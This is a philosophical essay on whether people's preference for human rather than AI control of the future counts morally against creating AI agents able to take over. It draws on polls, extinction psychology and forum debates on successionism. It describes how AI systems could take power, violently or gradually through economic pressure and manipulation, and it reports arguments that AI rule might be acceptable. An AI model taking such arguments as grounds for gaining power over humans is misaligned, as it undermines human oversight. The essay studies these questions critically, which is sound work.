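# Do Human Preferences About Who Controls the Future Count Morally Against Creating AI That Could Take Over?

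## The argument that human preferences count against AI takeover

Companies are building AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting in the world with little supervision. Some people who study these agents take seriously the possibility that later ones will run the world in place of humans. Most of the debate about this concerns harm, namely whether such agents would kill people or fill the future with things of no value. A smaller debate concerns human preferences. Most people seem not to want AI systems to run the world, and perhaps that fact, whatever explains it, is itself a moral reason not to build agents that could.

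An imaginary case isolates the preference for human control. A laboratory can create a large population of AI agents and knows how they would turn out. They would be conscious, happy, and just to one another and to humans. Within a few decades, they would write the laws, command the armies and decide who settles other planets. Humans would live longer and more comfortably than they do now, but under a government they could not remove. The laboratory explains all this and the public believes it, but seven in ten people still oppose creating the agents. When pressed, most of them say they want humans to decide how the future goes and give no further reason.

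The seven in ten have what we can call the control preference, which is the preference that humans, rather than AI systems, decide how the future goes. Anyone who ranks outcomes by their total well-being may see little to object to in AI systems taking control. Matthew Barnett (2025) made a version of this point in *The standard case for delaying AI*. He wrote that an asteroid that wiped out complex life would end civilisation, whereas AI systems that displaced humans could carry it on. He suspected that people who treat the two as equally catastrophic are favouring their own species for its own sake. The seven in ten might reply that they don't want the AI civilisation, but never claimed it would be worth less.

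### What counts as a takeover

AI takeover here means that AI systems gain decisive power over the world and humans lose it, whether by force or by lawful, gradual steps. Some writers use the term more narrowly, including the philosopher Adam Bales, who reserves it in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. The wider meaning suits a question about preferences because humans end up equally powerless whether AI systems seize power or humans gradually hand it over.

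Bales distinguishes several losses humans could suffer. Domination occurs when AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Power over others can also be legitimate, as when a basketball coach directs players with their consent and for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, where influence includes anything from a worldwide vote to the whims of one human dictator.

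In the laboratory's future, nobody is incapacitated. Whether anybody is dominated depends on what makes power legitimate. On one view that Bales discusses, power does not dominate people if it is exercised for their benefit. But everybody is disenfranchised, which is what the control preference is about. Bales mostly leaves open whether disenfranchisement is bad, though he notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control.

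A takeover could be violent, with AI systems killing, imprisoning or threatening people until they give way, or it could be peaceful. Bales points out that nations often get more from each other by trade than by war, that even the winner of a war suffers losses, and that humans under attack would fight back, perhaps with AI systems of their own. An AI system that wanted human labour might do better to pay for it. AI systems could still take power from humans without violence, through economic pressure and manipulation. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* (2026), an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, observed that in some gradual takeovers nobody violates anyone's property rights. People who object to a takeover because humanity didn't want it can still object to these cases, unlike people who object only to violence and theft.

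Creating agents able to take control is also different from a takeover. The laboratory might switch its agents on this year, and they might take over in twenty years or never. The argument is about creating the agents, since that is the choice humans can still make.

Whether creating AI that could take over frustrates human preferences, or only risks frustrating them, depends on what exactly people want. Bales distinguishes holding power from exercising it, and cites a tradition, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, on which a person can dominate another just by being able to interfere at will. If people want no AI system to be able to overrule them, then creating AI with that ability frustrates their preference immediately, however well the AI behaves. If they want only that humans in fact make the decisions, creating such AI only raises the chance that their preference will be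 frustrated.

### Preferences and their frustration

To prefer A to B is to favour A over B, whether weakly or strongly. A and B are ways the world might be, and they may have little to do with the life of the person who has the preference. For example, someone can prefer that a glacier not melt even if she will never visit it.

Many people presumably want human control as a means, because they expect AI rulers to be cruel or to do something worthless with the planets. This instrumental preference should disappear once they believe the laboratory's assurances. A final preference, which is a preference for something for its own sake, would remain. To tell the two apart, a person can imagine that their further aims would be met whether humans or AI ruled, and see whether they still want human control at all. Many people probably have both kinds of preference and would find it hard to say in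 what proportion.

A final preference can still change. This point came up in the comments on Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), a post that argues against successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for suitable AI systems to replace humans. One commenter objected that the preference for a human future can't be final, because people could come to find AI systems more lovable and drop it. Another replied that the opposite of "final" is "instrumental", and that a final preference may change like any other.

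Satisfying a preference is also different from feeling pleased. Suppose a woman leaves the only manuscript of her family's history with a friend, who promises to keep it safe but burns it. She never finds out, and she feels content whenever she thinks of it. She wanted the manuscript to survive, so her preference is frustrated, even though she feels the same as she would have if her friend had kept his promise.

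Whether philosophers think she has lost anything depends on their theory of well-being, which is their account of what makes a life go well for the person living it.

- Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter to well-being. The fire cost her nothing.
- Preference theorists hold that a life goes well in so far as its owner gets what she prefers. She is worse off from the moment the manuscript burns, and her ignorance doesn't help. (Some preference theorists count only preferences about one's own life, which makes trouble for the control preference later on.)
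- Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Frustration as such need not be on the list. She may still be worse off, because her friend betrayed her and she spent thirty years believing something false.

These answers also apply to the laboratory. A hedonist will count the public's distress at learning of the plan, but there will be no such distress if the laboratory keeps the plan secret. A preference theorist will count the frustration of people's preferences even if they never learn of the plan. An objective-list theorist might put self-government on the list, but that is a different argument, because losing self-government would then be bad for people whether or not they wanted it.

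### The argument in steps

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Existing humans prefer that humans, rather than AI systems, control the future.
2. Frustrating a preference is a pro tanto moral reason against an act, whether or not the preference is justified.
3. Creating AI agents able to take control frustrates this preference, or risks doing so.
4. So there is a pro tanto moral reason against creating such agents.

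A pro tanto reason has some weight, but other reasons can outweigh it. A preference is unjustified if its holder has no good reason for it. The seven in ten who could say nothing more in defense of their preference are an example, if they had no reason and weren't just unable to express one. "Existing humans" has to mean most existing humans, since some would welcome the agents.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about frustrating preferences. This claim fits best with preference utilitarianism, the view that acts are right in so far as they satisfy preferences, with each preference weighted by its strength, regardless of who holds it. But one can accept the claim without being a utilitarian, or even thinking that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. Someone might think that the friend wronged the woman by disregarding what she wanted, without taking a view on whether her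 life went any worse.

The words "or risks doing so" extend the argument to acts that only make takeover more likely. On the usual way of weighing risks, a reason against causing something is also a reason against making it more likely, with a weight proportional to the increase in probability. If takeover has probability *q* when a laboratory holds back and *p* when it goes ahead, the reason against going ahead has (*p* − *q*) times the weight that a certain takeover would give it. A laboratory that raises the probability from 10 to 15 per cent therefore has one-twentieth of the full reason to stop. If a rival would release equivalent agents next month anyway, *p* − *q* may be close to zero for any one laboratory but large for a treaty that binds them all, so the same preference can count for little against one company's decision and a great deal against the industry's.

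People have made this argument mostly piecemeal, in posts and comment threads on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites that host much of the informal discussion of AI risk. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, posted there in 2024, Barnett wrote that only one of the three moral perspectives he compared made a long delay look clearly beneficial, and that he found that perspective uncompelling. In the 2025 exchanges, people explicitly discussed human preferences about who controls the future.

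Panickssery based her opposition to AI takeover on a preference for her own kind, but she didn't claim that this preference counts morally. She compared it to her attachment to her family, whom she would not let anyone replace with smarter, kinder and happier people. She agreed that a definition of moral value requiring biological humans would be hard to justify, and she told a commenter that she saw no reason to think her personal preferences have anything to do with the right thing to do. She expected others to share her preferences and hoped to cooperate with them to prevent humanity's end. Those shared preferences could be the basis for a political coalition, but they don't yet give anyone who lacks them a reason to join.

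A commenter under her post went further and stated the second step of the argument almost word for word, though mostly without defending it. The commenter said that utilitarians need not welcome a better successor if they count what currently existing people want. Biology may explain why people don't want humanity to end, but "final goals need no justification", and they have moral weight just by existing. The commenter compared the end of humanity with a person's death. A dead person doesn't suffer from being dead, but nobody concludes that the wish to go on living counts for nothing.

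Other writers in the debate make a similar-sounding but weaker claim. An earlier forum essay, *It's OK to be biased towards humans*, answered the charge that clinging to human control is selfish with "let us be selfish". *Alignment and succession* says that people may have goals "just because you have them", without justifying them in objective language. Both allow people to defend what they want, but leave open whether anyone else has a reason to care. One of the essay's critics pointed out that the founders of AI companies have goals too, and that if everyone may pursue their own, the founders will build powerful AI, which will then pursue its goals.

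I think that objection is sound against a permission, but not against the numbered argument, which weighs the founders' wish to build by the same standard as everyone else's wish that they don't.

 The answer has a price, since the same scale must then hold the preferences of any AI agents that come to exist.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) objected on grounds of legitimacy that people who promote succession tend not to ask whether it should happen if living humans don't agree to it. He wrote that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways around that are force and trickery. His complaint is at least partly about consent, which may matter for reasons unrelated to adding up preferences. Kulveit and the commenter under Panickssery's post also largely assumed that most people share their view, and both described a wish that AI systems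 not replace humanity. That wish could be satisfied by a long-lived, comfortable human population under AI rule, even though the control preference would be frustrated.

The four steps don't imply that AI lives matter less than human ones. Counting an hour of an AI agent's happiness for exactly as much as an hour of a human's doesn't affect any of the premises. In the discussion of *Alignment and succession*, one participant asked another whether he would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot. Wanting a baby gives a couple a reason not to toss the coin, even if robots are worth just as much. The control preference works the same way on a larger scale, so a critic who suspects speciesism has to direct the charge at the preference itself and show that it is the sort of preference that shouldn't count.

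Someone could accept every step of the argument and still think the laboratory should go ahead, because other considerations can outweigh the reason that human preferences provide. The value of the AI lives can therefore still matter a great deal to the final decision. Similarly, if most residents of a town want to keep an old cinema, even for no reason they can give, the council has a reason not to knock it down, but it may still do so if the town needs a hospital and there is no other site. For AI, one competing consideration is medical progress. Barnett stressed that advanced AI might speed up medicine enough to save many people now alive who would die during a long delay, and he thought the clearest trade-off was whether the present generation finds the risk of takeover acceptable. The preferences of living people then count on both sides, since the seven in ten who want humans in charge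 also want to stay alive.

Forum writers produced the argument, but most of the tools for judging it come from academic philosophy. Philosophers have long disputed whether a frustrated preference harms someone who never learns it was frustrated, and whether preferences about strangers, or about the centuries after one's death, count at all. They have also asked how to treat preferences that come from prejudice, and whether anyone has a reason to create a happy being who would otherwise never exist.

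## What people prefer: survival, human rule or a good future

The argument's first premise is a claim about what people want, so opinion polls should be able to test it. In June 2026, 86 per cent of likely voters in the United States agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). This result is consistent with the premise but doesn't establish it, because some of those voters may want humans in charge whatever happens, while others may only want AI systems not to hurt them. Only the first group would still object to the laboratory's agents, which hurt nobody.

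### Five things people might want

Someone who opposes AI takeover might want to stay alive, or might want humanity to continue after she dies. She might want humans to hold power, which is the control preference, or she might only want the future to go well, whoever runs it. She might also want a say before power changes hands. People seldom separate these preferences, probably because a takeover that killed everyone would frustrate nearly all of them, but other futures would satisfy some and frustrate others.

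| Future | Staying alive | Humanity continuing | Humans holding power | A good future | A say beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone, then build a happy civilisation | Frustrated | Frustrated | Frustrated | Disputed | Frustrated |
| The laboratory goes ahead against the public's wishes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied | Frustrated |
| The same future, after voters approve it | Satisfied | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
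| Under kind AI rule, humans stop having children and die out | Satisfied | Frustrated | Frustrated | Disputed | Depends on how AI rule began |
| One human seizes power with obedient AI systems and rules cruelly | At risk | Satisfied | Satisfied, read literally | Frustrated | Frustrated |

Some entries are disputed because people disagree about what makes a future good. A hedonist could be content with happy AI systems, though the killing would count against the first future. Someone who thinks no future without humans can be good cannot separate the second preference from the fourth.

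The three losses Bales distinguishes bear on different preferences. Disenfranchisement frustrates the control preference. Incapacitation threatens people's lives and comfort, and AI systems could cause it without giving anyone orders, just by taking the resources people need. Domination is harder to match to one preference because it requires illegitimate power. People who mainly want a say before AI takes power might not feel dominated by an AI government they had voted for, even if they could never vote it out.

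Humanity could survive without ruling, as it does in the laboratory's future. Bales mentions that humans could also conceivably still direct civilisation, in a sense, after dying out, if AI systems carried out a plan they had left behind. Anyone who finds no comfort in this cares about more than whose decisions prevail.

Gradual takeovers make it harder for people to have a say. Bales notes that many AI systems with modest goals might together deprive humans of influence, even if none of them aims to. If a company hands its purchasing to AI systems and a ministry hands over its budget, but nobody ever decides that AI systems should run the country, there is no obvious time to hold a referendum.

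It is also unclear how much of the future people want humans to run. In one scenario Bales describes, humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. He considers humanity largely disenfranchised in this scenario, because it has no say in most of what civilisation does. But a voter who wants her own country to govern itself would have lost nothing, and she may not care who runs the other planets. Bales also raises the possibility that AI systems influence civilisation indirectly, by shaping what humans believe and want. He doesn't call this disenfranchisement, but he thinks it raises similar issues, and people who want humans to decide would presumably feel cheated by it.

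### Which humans would have to rule

Read literally, the control preference permits rule by a single human dictator, which many people who want human control presumably don't want. In a survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 65 per cent rated the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The same share said this about power becoming concentrated in whoever creates it.

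People who object to both an AI takeover and a human dictatorship may do so because they want power to remain widely shared. If so, a human dictator with an obedient robot army would frustrate their preference about as much as an AI takeover would. One could test this by asking them to choose between a human dictator and an AI government that would treat them equally well. Those who choose the dictator care about what kind of being rules, while those with no preference may care only that power is shared.

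In practice, a human dictator and an AI might not treat people equally well. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by one person or a small group, though he called his piece a rough research note. He argued that developers train AI models to be kind and honest and can monitor them closely, while evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness. He added that people who seize power are likely to be unusually ruthless, and more prone than AI systems to sadism and revenge. But he conceded that a takeover would be evidence that the AI's training had gone wrong, and that AI values are harder to predict than human ones. These arguments concern how good the future would be, so a person could accept them all and still prefer the dictator because he is human, even if she would be worse off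 under him.

If people want shared power, the argument against creating such AI is weaker for the many who already live under governments they cannot remove. An AI takeover would change who rules them, but they have no share of power to lose, so it would frustrate their preference only by ending any hope of gaining one.

Uploaded people, whose brains would be scanned and run as computer programs, are a borderline case. They might remember their childhoods and miss their mothers, yet they would run on the same hardware as AI systems. Rule by uploaded people would frustrate a preference for rule by biological humans but satisfy a preference for rule by minds with a human past.

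AI "descendants" would have no such past, though companies would have trained them on human writing. In the discussion that followed his 2025 essay, Barnett compared their succession to the way each human generation replaces the last, since there too everyone who once ran the world dies and newcomers take over. A critic answered that shared genes and culture make the next generation of humans much more likely to hold the present generation's values. Someone who opposes AI rule for that reason alone has only an instrumental preference for human rule. She wants certain values to prevail, and should have no objection to AI systems that hold them. A grandmother has a final preference if she would still want her grandchildren to be in charge after learning that AI systems would uphold her values better than her grandchildren would.

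### What the polls measured

Americans don't seem to have a general aversion to creating AI. In a survey published in July (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026), 49.5 per cent of respondents disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2 per cent disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. Neither question mentioned AI taking control, so these respondents could still prefer that humans control the future.

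Questions about control draw much larger majorities. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Besides the statement about an off switch, the poll included two others on control. It found that 84 per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure that someone addresses it, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. No more than 8 per cent disagreed with any of the three statements. The poll asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with each statement separately, which tends to inflate agreement. When asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 66 per cent chose the standards and 21 per cent chose the ban.

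Of these questions, the one about the off switch comes closest to the control preference. People who want an off switch want humans to be able to overrule AI systems, even if nobody ever has to. But they may want this only for safety, just as train passengers want an emergency brake even though most of them don't mind who drives.

Distrust could explain much of the demand for human control. People who expect AI systems to decide badly will prefer human decisions even if they don't care about human rule for its own sake. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Only 5 per cent trusted it a great deal and 18 per cent a fair amount, while 28 per cent answered "not much" and 36 per cent "not at all". According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72 per cent of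 US adults have used at least one major AI tool, but Americans prefer humans to make consequential decisions.

To find out whether people object to AI for reasons other than distrust, a pollster has to stipulate that the AI would do better. Quinnipiac University (2026) did this in March, asking people who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. A combination of AI and a human was chosen by 81 per cent, a human alone by 14 per cent and AI alone by 3 per cent. The 14 per cent would apparently sacrifice accuracy to keep AI out. The majority's answer is harder to interpret, because people might want a human involved for its own sake or might think that two readers catch more than one. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the result as a sign of distrust. Wanting a doctor to look at one's scan is also very different from wanting humans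 to govern.

The 2025 survey asked about reasons more directly. Bryson Gillette interviewed people by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October, described superhuman AI to them, and asked them to rate possible reasons not to build it. Human extinction was a good reason for 66 per cent of them, and the same share thought so about AI systems becoming impossible to control. Sixty-five per cent thought the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason, and 61 per cent, the lowest share, chose the transformation of human society and values.

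These figures are so close that many respondents may not have distinguished between the worries at all. The figures were also close among both the respondents who knew most about what AI can already do and those who knew least. Among those who knew most, 75 per cent rated the replacement of human decision-making a good reason, and 79 per cent said the same of extinction. Among those who knew least, the figures were 49 and 48 per cent.

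In the same survey, 64 per cent of respondents said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it has been shown to be safe and controllable (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Of all respondents, 30 per cent chose "never", so about 34 per cent would accept superhuman AI given proof that it is safe and controllable.

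The 34 per cent may care about more than avoiding harm, because the answer they chose required AI to be both safe and controllable. The laboratory's agents are safe but nobody can control them, so people who would welcome those agents and people who would refuse them could both have chosen this answer. The "never" answer, which 30 per cent chose, is also ambiguous. Those respondents might want humans to rule whatever the consequences, or they might doubt that anyone could ever prove such a system safe.

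In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. He posted results from the first 14,866 respondents, but they chose to take a survey accompanying his book, so they can't be treated as representative of the public. The question also let respondents imagine AI rulers as either kind or cruel.

No study found so far separates a final preference for human rule from fear of harm. A suitable one would describe two futures in which people live equally well, one under a human government and one under AI systems, and ask which future respondents prefer. In other versions, the human ruler could be a dictator, or voters could have approved AI rule in advance. Respondents might refuse to believe that AI rulers would stay kind for centuries, so the researchers would also have to check what people had imagined. (Whether these considered answers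 should count for more than people's first reactions is a question about idealised preferences.)

### How people judge human extinction

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. In each of three samples of 143 to 251 people, between 66 and 70 per cent said it would be bad, and between 21 and 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad. Participants mostly imagined a catastrophe involving a great deal of suffering, but fear of a painful death can't fully explain their answers, because on average they thought extinction would be bad even without suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

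An earlier set of experiments tried to isolate what people mind about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked participants to rank three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people
- a catastrophe that kills everyone

Most participants ranked nobody dying as best, 80 per cent of people dying as worse and everyone dying as worst, but people disagree about which step down is bigger. The first step is bigger if deaths are what matter, but if losing humanity's whole future matters more, the second is bigger and extinction is uniquely bad.

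Among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent in Britain and 19 per cent in the United States judged extinction uniquely bad. Other participants read that the catastrophe would leave people unable to have children instead of killing them. The share rose to 47 per cent in Britain and 29 per cent in the United States, though the American increase was not statistically significant. This condition comes closest to separating humanity's continuation from people's own survival, and a large minority still thought the end of humanity was the bigger loss.

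Another group read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future that was better than today in every way. In this group, 77 per cent of the British participants and 67 per cent of the Americans judged extinction uniquely bad. So for many people, the importance of humanity's survival seems to depend on how good its future would be.

It doesn't follow that the participants would object to AI successors. In the utopian version, Schubert and colleagues told them that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". AI systems trained on human writing might preserve much of both. The participants compared a human future with an empty one, and they might have answered differently if the alternative had been a flourishing AI civilisation. Schubert and colleagues also didn't ask them who should govern if humans survive.

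### How strong the preference is

Barnett argued that most people want humanity to continue, but not very strongly. This was part of his case that people alive today have reason to accept a small risk of takeover in return for faster medical progress. He reasoned that if people cared deeply about future generations, they would save most of their income for their descendants or for humanity at large. Instead, they spend most of it on themselves and their children. He accepted that people have some preference for preserving humanity beyond their wish not to die, but thought it was typically not much stronger than that wish.

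His critic replied that individuals save little because they don't expect their savings to affect humanity's survival. Even if people in past centuries had saved much of their income for future generations, it would hardly have changed humanity's chances.

The reply is right that declining to save may reveal little about how much someone values humanity's survival. Suppose a woman could save an extra $10,000 and believes that this would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a billion. If she weighs costs against expected benefits and still doesn't save the money, she shows only that humanity's survival is worth less than $10 trillion to her, since a billionth of that is $10,000. More generally, someone who declines to pay a cost *c* to raise the probability of survival by *d* shows only that survival is worth less to her than *c*/*d*. If she thinks *d* is close to zero, this limit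 is too high to tell anyone much.

Coleman and colleagues found the kind of beliefs the critic described. On a scale from 1 to 7, their participants rated typical citizens' ability to reduce the risk of extinction at 3.04 on average and governments' at 5.78. The median participant thought that 2 per cent of global income goes towards reducing the risk and that 11 per cent should. Nobody had to pay, so the 11 per cent may overstate their support for spending. Still, people can consistently want society to spend more while saving little themselves if they think that only society can make a difference.

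People might also save little for posterity because they doubt there will be one. In the economic model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the risk of extinction makes people impatient, because it is better to consume early if they may not get the chance later. A preference for human control also differs from a desire to save, because someone can care a great deal that future people govern themselves without wanting to make them richer.

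Barnett can still point to how people rank public priorities. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. People could have ranked it low because they think extinction is unlikely as much as because they care little about it. The median American in one of the samples put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and said it would have to be 30 per cent for preventing extinction to be the top priority.

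But priorities are an unreliable guide to how much people care. In one experiment, first asking participants about a risk to a city of a million people lowered the median probability they required from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but hardly changed their priorities. The wording matters too. Schubert and colleagues had found that Americans, on average, considered funding work against extinction more important than funding areas such as education and healthcare.

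Barnett also compared two scenarios in a thought experiment. In the first, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia, after which all humans die painlessly and sentient aliens colonise the world. In the second, everyone alive gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a completely distinct set of biological humans replaces them. He suspected that most people would far prefer the first, even though humanity goes extinct. He admitted that the comparison doesn't apply directly to AI, but thought it showed that preserving humanity is probably far from what people care about most.

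He is probably right about what people would choose. That choice would show that people don't put humanity's continuation above everything else, but they could still have a very strong preference for it. Someone might gladly give up fifty years of utopia to have humans inherit the world, yet refuse to give up ninety-eight years of it and endure two years of misery. The new humans in the second scenario are also strangers, not anyone's grandchildren, so if people want humanity to continue partly for the sake of their families and the things they have built, that scenario gives them little of what they want.

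The critic also imagined a vote on whether to accept a significantly higher likelihood of extinction in exchange for a few extra years of life, and he thought the outcome would be predictable. A vote would avoid the problem with saving, since the policy could affect everyone's chances. But this is also a guess about how people would choose, and it concerns humanity's survival, which the laboratory's agents do not threaten.

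A fairer test of the control preference would keep everything the same except who governs. Everyone would get a hundred good years and their descendants would live equally well in both futures, but a human government would rule one and AI systems would rule the other. Researchers could then ask how many of those years a person would give up to have humans govern. The more time someone would give up, the stronger their preference. If such preferences count at all, even weak ones could add up, since one month from each of five billion people comes to more than 400 million years of life.

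## Whether a preference needs a justification to count

The argument's second premise is that unjustified preferences count. If that is right, even a weak preference for human control would have some weight. The premise seems plausible for a woman who wants a blue front door and can't say why. It seems much less plausible for a man who wants to drink from a bottle because he thinks the bleach in it is water. Neither has a good reason for the preference, but only the man's rests on a false belief.

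### Four ways to be unjustified

- A preference is *unexplained* if its holder can give no reason for it. She may have a reason that she can't put into words, or she may want the thing for its own sake and have nothing further to offer.
- A preference is *misinformed* if it depends on a false belief, as the wish to drink the bleach does.
- A preference is *biased* if it comes from a distortion in how someone compares the options, such as an attachment to whatever is already in place.
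- A preference is *partial* if it favours the holder's own group although no relevant difference sets that group apart.

One preference can have several of these faults. The seven in ten people who oppose the laboratory's agents have an unexplained preference, but a critic may also suspect that it comes from habit or from loyalty to their own kind, and would need different evidence for each suspicion. A wish to hurt someone might have none of the four faults, so hostile preferences must be wrong for some other reason.

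### Where reasons run out

A preference can count even when no further reason supports it. Suppose a man takes tablets for his blood pressure because he doesn't want a stroke, and he doesn't want a stroke because he wants to go on living. He might give a reason for that too, such as his garden, but eventually he will run out of reasons, and nobody would take away his tablets because of that. If a preference counted only when a further reason supported it, his wish to live would not count, and neither would his wish for the tablets, since he wants them only in order to live.

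*It's OK to be biased towards humans* applies the same thought to humanity: "At some point, the buck stops." When a commenter objected to arbitrary moral distinctions, the author asked which moral consideration isn't arbitrary at some level. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a justification only from people who favour humans, but it doesn't show that all stopping points are equally good.

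Some creatures can't give reasons at all. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* points out that a mouse's pain matters to the mouse even though it can't say so, and that preference utilitarians can count wishes nobody has stated. If a mouse's wishes count without reasons, it would be odd to require reasons from voters. (A mouse in pain does at least want something about its own experience, whereas voters' wishes about government reach much further.)

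The economist John Harsanyi defended a principle he called preference autonomy. He wrote that the ultimate criterion for deciding what is good or bad for someone can only be "his own wants and his own preferences". He rejected hedonism partly because people often care more about achieving something in the world than about how it makes them feel. For example, someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend. Harsanyi also rejected G. E. Moore's view that utility consists in valuable states of mind, such as those involved in philosophy or friendship, because people want other things too and he couldn't see how anyone would prove that they shouldn't.

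In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi imagined a gifted young man named Peter, who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer might rightly say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects. The observer might also say that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, but Harsanyi saw no rational way to show that Peter should choose by that standard if he has no wish to. By the same reasoning, telling the seven in ten that an AI civilisation would be more valuable doesn't show that they want the wrong thing.

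Álvaro de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, called Harsanyi's principle a disturbing answer to the question of how to judge a person's quality of life. T. M. Scanlon objected that it reverses the order of explanation, since people want friends because friendship is good for them. Harsanyi replied that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who couldn't enjoy company. If Scanlon is right, a defender of the control preference has to show that human self-government is good for people, not just that they want it.

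Harsanyi's view also offers uncertain support to defenders of the control preference. His principle concerns what is good for the person who has the preference, and he wanted to exclude preferences about other people's lives from the social total. That exclusion doesn't depend on whether a preference is justified, so a defender can accept his case for autonomy while contesting the exclusion.

### Preferring one's own

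Panickssery uses the comparison with her family to defend partial preferences. She doesn't claim that her relatives are better than the people who might replace them, and she told a commenter that it would be weird to expect others to prefer her family to their own. Her preference can still give other people a reason to act, because they can take account of it without sharing it. Suppose a nurse could swap two newborn babies before anyone noticed. The nurse has no favourite, and both babies would go to good homes. She still has a reason not to swap them, because each couple wants its own child.

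The laboratory's agents wouldn't replace anyone, however, so a closer comparison is a kind and competent stranger who permanently takes over a family's household. The family keeps its rooms and eats better than before, but the stranger decides where the children go to school and when everyone goes to bed. Most families would object, even if they were told that the stranger's decisions were better. But this case gives less support than it seems to for the view that preferences count without a justification, because the family may have a right to run its own home, and that right would explain the objection without appealing to the family's preferences.

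### Urges and where they come from

Panickssery wrote that biology had hardwired her preference for her own kind. One commenter answered that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who vigorously oppose him, and that he works very hard to set it aside. Another thought the analogy was bad because aggression sabotages the other things people want, while a preference for humans needn't. The reply was that having an innate drive differs from endorsing it. Preferring humans does conflict with some people's other aims, such as promoting happiness in every kind of being.

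The urge to hurt opponents is a confusing example because the harm would be objectionable even if someone endorsed the urge. Harsanyi's example of Jack, a heavy smoker, is clearer. Jack decides after much thought that he should quit, but he usually gives in to the urge to smoke. Harsanyi held that Jack's genuine preference is still to quit, as Jack shows by seeking medical help.

If Harsanyi is right about Jack, an urge that a person disowns counts for less than a preference she endorses. But she can endorse a preference without having a justification for it. Panickssery seems content to prefer her own kind. The objection applies to people who feel drawn to human rule and wish they didn't, who may include some successionists.

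Harsanyi also set aside what he called spurious preferences, such as the compulsion to wash one's hands dozens of times a day, or tastes that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated. He suspected a psychological disturbance in John Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. He thought that explanation becomes more likely the more pointless a preference looks. The control preference isn't pointless in this way, since even people who lack it can easily understand it.

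Evolution raises a different doubt, because if people who favoured their own kind left more descendants, those descendants would feel attached to humanity whether or not human rule was best. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives several reasons not to trust evolution's results. Modern conditions differ from ancestral ones, so a sweet tooth that once helped people survive now makes them ill. More fundamentally, natural selection favours traits that spread genes, which may have included cruelty and cheating, and those traits may not make anyone's life go well.

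An evolutionary explanation of a preference doesn't justify it. This is a problem for one of Panickssery's commenters, who tried to derive moral value from evolutionary theory and concluded that AI systems don't matter because they didn't evolve, and for anyone who treats their own attachment to human rule as evidence that human rule is better. But it isn't obviously a problem for someone who merely wants humans to rule. People who learn why humans crave sugar don't stop liking it as a result, and in liking it they hadn't made a claim that the explanation could undermine. The wish to go on living presumably has an evolutionary origin too.

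Opposition to human rule may also have a suspicious origin. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes AI progress and its risks as painful to think about, which helps ideologies spread if they present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. If a suspicious origin were enough to dismiss a view, this account would be grounds for dismissing successionism too.

### The reversal test

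Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the others had. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service.

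Their test for this bias is to consider the opposite change. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. If she thinks lowering it would be bad too, she must believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. She therefore has to explain why it is, and if she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

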